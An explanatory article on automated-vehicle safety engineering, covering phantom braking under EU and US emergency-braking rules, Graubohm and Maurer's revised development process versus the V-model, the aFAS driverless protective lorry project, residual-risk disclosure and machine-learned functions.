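Automatic emergency braking has been compulsory for new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that one driver's account of a crash prompted hundreds of similar reports, with more than 300 detailed accounts by mid-2025. Many drivers described abrupt braking on motorways or clear roads. These accounts show that customers experience unwanted braking, but not how often, because the drivers chose to come forward and the total distance driven by the affected models is unknown. Manufacturers say that active input from the driver usually overrides the braking. The Darmstadt study gives reason to doubt that a startled driver will always provide the right input.

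UN Regulation No. 152 sets the technical requirements for emergency brakes in cars. Manufacturers must design the brake to avoid reacting when no collision is imminent and demonstrate this during approval. The regulation does not set a maximum number of unjustified brakings per kilometre.

In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking in all new vehicles by September 2029. Automotive News reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) that an industry alliance had asked the agency to reconsider parts of the rule, arguing that its high test speeds and strict requirements would cause more false braking and more rear-end collisions. Car makers have a commercial interest in easier tests, but their argument is plausible because avoiding a collision at high speed requires the early braking that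 the Audi project had ruled out.

The US rule, as adopted in 2024, also includes track tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in another it passes between two parked cars. The system must not brake strongly in either test. These tests can confirm that developers have dealt with two known causes of unjustified braking, but a few runs on a track cannot show that such braking happens less than once in 10 million km.

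## How later editions changed the process

Maurer's chapter also appeared in the corrected second edition of 2012. For the third edition, in 2015, he wrote a chapter with Andreas Reschka and Jens Rieken on systems that warn of frontal collisions, make them less severe or prevent them. According to Graubohm and Maurer, that chapter covers the background of the Audi project, the progress in perception that made such systems possible and the remaining uncertainty about when they should intervene. Rieken and colleagues published the English version in 2016.

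The fourth edition of 2024 has a new title, *Handbuch Assistiertes und Automatisiertes Fahren* ("Handbook of assisted and automated driving"). Graubohm and Maurer's chapter, which they put online in August 2025, again covers design in general, but for self-driving vehicles. They kept the circle from the Audi brake and call its inner loop "concept iteration". Testing, which was part of the 2009 chapter's title, now has its own chapter by Eckstein and Winner.

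### No driver to fall back on

The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must monitor the traffic. At Level 3, the car monitors it and the driver takes over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within a limited area or under certain conditions. Graubohm and Maurer write about Level 3 and above.

A driver can still react if an emergency brake misses an obstacle, but nobody else will brake if a driverless car misses one. Developers of driverless cars cannot use the Audi rule of waiting until the driver has run out of options, because the car makes every decision from the start of the journey. They also can't use human driving ability as an informal measure of acceptable risk. Salem and colleagues find that from Level 3 upwards there is neither a specified level of reasonable risk nor a common understanding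 of which measures would achieve it.

A driverless vehicle therefore needs sensors, actuators, control units and software that contribute nothing to an ordinary journey but keep the vehicle safe in unfamiliar situations or after a part has failed. Graubohm and Maurer point out that the cost of this hardware can force a company to change what it set out to build.

The developers also do not know all their requirements at the start. They can write a safety concept only for a function they have already defined, but work on the safety concept may change any part of that definition. They have to reconcile the wishes of passengers with those of pedestrians, cyclists and society at large. They have to guess which sensors will be ready for production and what they will cost, and they do not know whether people will behave differently around a driverless car.

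Safety also depends on how the parts work together. A perception unit may report an obstacle within its permitted delay and the brakes may respond within theirs, but their combined delay may still be too long. Graubohm and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson for the point that a system can become dangerous even if every component meets its requirements.

### Criticism of the V-model

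The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, shares Maurer's objection that the V-model assumes complete requirements. He also considers its top-down approach unrealistic, because companies usually modify existing systems and reuse components instead of designing everything from scratch. Breaking a system-wide requirement down into properties of the system's parts is also difficult. He criticises the model for leaving verification and testing until after implementation.

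Sifakis reports that modern software engineers have abandoned the V-model for agile methods, in which they write code and revise the design together in short cycles. Graubohm and Maurer repeat this but leave out his view that the main merit of agile methods is their criticism of the V-model, and that they are not a disciplined way to develop a system. The omission matters because Graubohm and Maurer present their own short iterations as agile. They partly address his concern by having developers document each iteration so that the next one can reuse the safety analysis and requirements.

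Graubohm and Maurer also find gaps in the established guidelines. VDI 2206, a German guideline for products that combine mechanics, electronics and software, lets developers go through the V several times but still assumes they have the requirements at the beginning. The guideline uses an electromechanical car brake as its running example but does not discuss hazard analysis in any detail. ISO 26262 requires this analysis in a concept phase, but its diagram shows that phase as a single block in front of the V.

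The later editions keep the V-model's phases because these still show the general course of development, and because the safety standards arrange their steps in a V. The revised process takes its concept phase from ISO 26262 and its later phases from VDI 2206. Graubohm and colleagues gave the practical reason in 2017 that car makers can introduce a process more easily if it matches the way they already work. Graubohm and colleagues dropped the V shape to make the repeated return to the start visible.

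### What the revised process adds

The process still begins with a benefit to the customer, from which the developers collect ideas and use cases. The additions come after that:

1. The developers write an item definition, which describes the intended function, its preliminary structure and its operating environment.
2. They carry out a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262 and set safety goals, which are top-level requirements such as staying within the lane.
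3. They develop a functional safety concept. It describes the mechanisms that will achieve the safety goals, without choosing hardware or software.
4. They check whether the function would still succeed on the market with the restrictions that the safety concept imposes. Maurer's earlier version also asked about price and brand, but before the developers had a safety concept.
5. Once the functional requirements are complete, they choose sensors, control units and actuators. A technical safety concept specifies how these components will carry out the safety requirements.
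6. They can now return to the concept phase a second time if no available technology meets the requirements.
7. After building a prototype, they validate safety and function separately. Safety validation checks whether the safety concept works well enough in the intended environment, and functional validation checks whether the prototype delivers the original benefit.

A vehicle that stopped whenever a shadow fell across the lane marking might pass safety validation, but it would be of little use.

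The most important change is that developers must revise the function if they cannot find a workable safety concept, for example by restricting the operating area or giving up a use case. Graubohm and Maurer call this principle "safety by design" and contrast it with relying on good professional practice and expecting final tests to show that the product is safe enough. Final tests are a weak basis for release because detecting rare errors requires driving long distances.

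The inner loop also takes more work. In Maurer's version, developers could reject an idea after a few discussions. They now write an item definition, analyse hazards and draft a safety concept before they can be confident that the idea is worth a prototype. This is still much less work than building one, but the saving is smaller than in Maurer's version.

### A driverless lorry on the hard shoulder

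Graubohm and Maurer illustrate the process with aFAS, a research project that developed a driverless protective vehicle for motorway works. Such a vehicle follows slowly behind a working vehicle on the hard shoulder and shields it from passing traffic. A person driving one risks life-threatening injuries if an inattentive motorist crashes into it, so the project began with the aim of protecting workers. The lorry maker MAN led a group of suppliers, universities and public road authorities. Stolte, Reschka and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Automated Driving*, describe the project as the first unmanned operation of a vehicle in public traffic on German roads.

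In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) explain that the item definition included four operating modes. In manual mode, a person drives as usual. In follow mode, the vehicle stays about 90 metres behind the working vehicle and uses its sensors to detect that vehicle and the hard shoulder markings. In coupled mode, it closes the gap to about 10 metres to pass motorway entries and exits, relying mainly on motion data that the working vehicle sends by radio. In "safe halt", it stops and stays where it is. The unmanned vehicle was limited to 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h.

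The partners had also planned for the vehicle to drive round an obstacle on the hard shoulder by entering the right-hand traffic lane, but they dropped this use case during the hazard analysis. Graubohm and Maurer emphasise that the manoeuvre posed a danger in moving traffic that the project could not have controlled in the time available. Keeping it would also have ruled out the simple safety rule that the automated vehicle must never cross the line into the traffic lane. Stolte and colleagues, writing while the project was still running, say that the feature was technically too challenging for its limited resources. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest that a better-funded project might have kept the manoeuvre.

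After changing the item definition, the partners completed the analysis with 17 safety goals. Three apply in every mode, such as preventing unintended mode changes. Four apply when a person is driving, because the automation could interfere with the steering and brakes at normal road speeds. The other ten apply to the automated modes and include staying on the hard shoulder, detecting the working vehicle and stopping when the vehicle leaves its permitted tolerances.

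The analysis also changed how strictly the partners had to develop each part. At first, the goal of staying on the hard shoulder received the highest integrity level, D, which applied to the perception, the control logic and the actuators. The partners then added a goal that limits how sharply the automation can steer, so that the vehicle would drift into the traffic lane more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react. The steering limit received level D, and the goal of staying on the hard shoulder dropped to level B.

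At 12 km/h, a vehicle heading 30 degrees away from the direction of the road moves about 1.7 metres sideways every second, but at 5 degrees it moves only 0.3 metres. With this change, the strictest requirement applies to a limit on a single quantity rather than to camera images and complex software, and developers can check that limit far more easily.

The partners assigned no integrity level to detecting obstacles on the hard shoulder, only ordinary quality management, because they judged that the people involved could generally control the situation at the vehicle's low speed. This would be surprising for a driverless taxi, and it shows how much the project's success depended on its narrow task.

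The inner loop's reliance on expert judgement is a weakness. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that, before their project began, the experts underestimated the work needed for the control logic and the operator's display. If the display shows the wrong mode, for example, the vehicle could enter the traffic lane and cause a severe accident. During the analysis, the group also found functions that the item definition had left out or described inconsistently. It rated severity and controllability purely from experience. The researchers warn that relying only on experts could lead developers to miss scenarios and build unsafe systems.

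The partners then turned the safety goals into requirements for individual components. *Functional Safety Concept Generation within the Process of Preliminary Design* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2019) contains the full set of functional safety requirements and part of the argument that the vehicle is safe. The industrial partners worked out the technical details and built the vehicle.

Testing started on a closed track, continued on a new motorway that had not yet opened and ended in traffic on the section chosen for the demonstration. Throughout the tests, a driver on board could intervene. The team also deliberately introduced faults to see whether the safety mechanisms responded. In the public demonstration in 2018, the protective vehicle drove in traffic with nobody on board. The person responsible sat in the working vehicle ahead and could only stop the protective vehicle by radio.

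The demonstration showed that the concept could work, but a short drive could reveal little about rare failures. Other researchers have since adopted the hazard analysis. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies the procedure to vehicles in a depot and identifies eight hazards that could arise if a function fails, does too much, does too little or works intermittently. These vehicles are also fairly slow, with a top speed of 25 miles per hour in the analysis, so the study does not show how well the procedure works in ordinary traffic.

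### Does the process describe practice?

Graubohm and Maurer say their process describes actual practice rather than an ideal, and a 2014 article they cite gives this claim some independent support. In it, Sexton and colleagues report that developers of vehicle electronics already run an informal cycle of early hazard analysis and design decisions alongside the V-model.

Graubohm and Maurer advise developers to use the process as a reference for planning and monitoring projects, and to change the function when no satisfactory safety concept exists. Their own example, aFAS, departs from the process in places. The project partners had already made some decisions about control units when they wrote the safety requirements, which were supposed to be solution-neutral, and market analysis mattered little because aFAS was a research project.

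The evidence for the process comes mainly from the Audi brake and aFAS, and Maurer was involved in both. Graubohm and Maurer used the experience of aFAS to revise the process, so the project cannot be an independent test of the revision. In 2017 Graubohm and colleagues expected industrial case studies to provide an evaluation, but the 2024 chapter still uses aFAS as its worked example. Even if such studies confirmed that companies work this way, they would not show that the process makes vehicles safer.

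### Disclosing the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Graubohm and Maurer consider it impossible to prove that an automated vehicle has none, at least while it drives in traffic as we know it. Even a tightly restricted operating area contains an unlimited number of distinguishable situations, and developers cannot predict everything that other people will do. Developers can reduce the risk by narrowing the function or the area, but they cannot eliminate it while the vehicle drives in traffic.

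Hazard analysis cannot close this gap. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied a method that traces how wrong commands within a system can lead to a hazard. They started with a driverless car coming too close to a pedestrian, either because it fails to stop or because it leaves its lane, and derived 14 unsafe commands. Because the method starts from hazards that the analysts have already named, it will miss the commands and circumstances that lead to any dangerous behaviour they overlook.

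Graubohm and Maurer want developers to disclose the remaining risks and their causes during design, so that the public can debate how much risk is acceptable. This gives people outside the company a say while developers can still change the function. The people exposed to the risk include pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose to buy the vehicle.

The proposal faces practical obstacles. Companies normally keep their hazard analyses confidential, although the aFAS partners published theirs in full. ISO 26262 is also little help with the figures. Salem and colleagues point out that it neither states what overall risk is acceptable nor quantifies how much its measures reduce the risk. A 2022 European regulation requires manufacturers of automated driving systems to define acceptance criteria for residual risk. Salem and colleagues regard such criteria as a matter for society to negotiate,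 and note that people disagree even about whether "safety" includes damage to property.

Developers can disclose how they searched for hazards, which risks they found and what they assumed about any they missed. The public could then judge whether the search was thorough, but not how large the unknown risk is.

### Functions based on machine learning

With machine learning, developers train software on examples instead of writing every rule themselves. Graubohm and Maurer warn that this requires exhaustive training data and additional tests of robustness and safety, because people usually cannot interpret the trained software. They want developers to plan for the data and the tests during the concept phase.

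Sifakis goes further, arguing that developers cannot verify machine-learned components because they do not build them from requirements. Nobody specifies how a dog looks different from a cat, so developers have nothing to check the software's internal rules against. This undermines the V-model's pairing of requirements with test cases.

Developers can still set requirements for the results. To show that a function overlooks fewer than one pedestrian in a million, they would need about 3 million independent encounters without a miss, by the formula used above for unjustified braking. If they retrained the function, they would have to start the count again. They also learn how well the function performs only after collecting data and training it, which is too late to get much of the saving from an early concept iteration.

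Sifakis concludes that developers of such systems should stop trying to guarantee trustworthiness at design time alone. He wants controllers that monitor the system in operation and limit the harm when something goes wrong. The aFAS vehicle already did this in a simple form by stopping when it left its permitted tolerances. But Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, note that this simple safe state helped make the project possible. Developers of vehicles with a wider range of functions would struggle to define a safe state for every situation. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, cannot stop almost anywhere the way a lorry moving at walking pace on the hard shoulder can.
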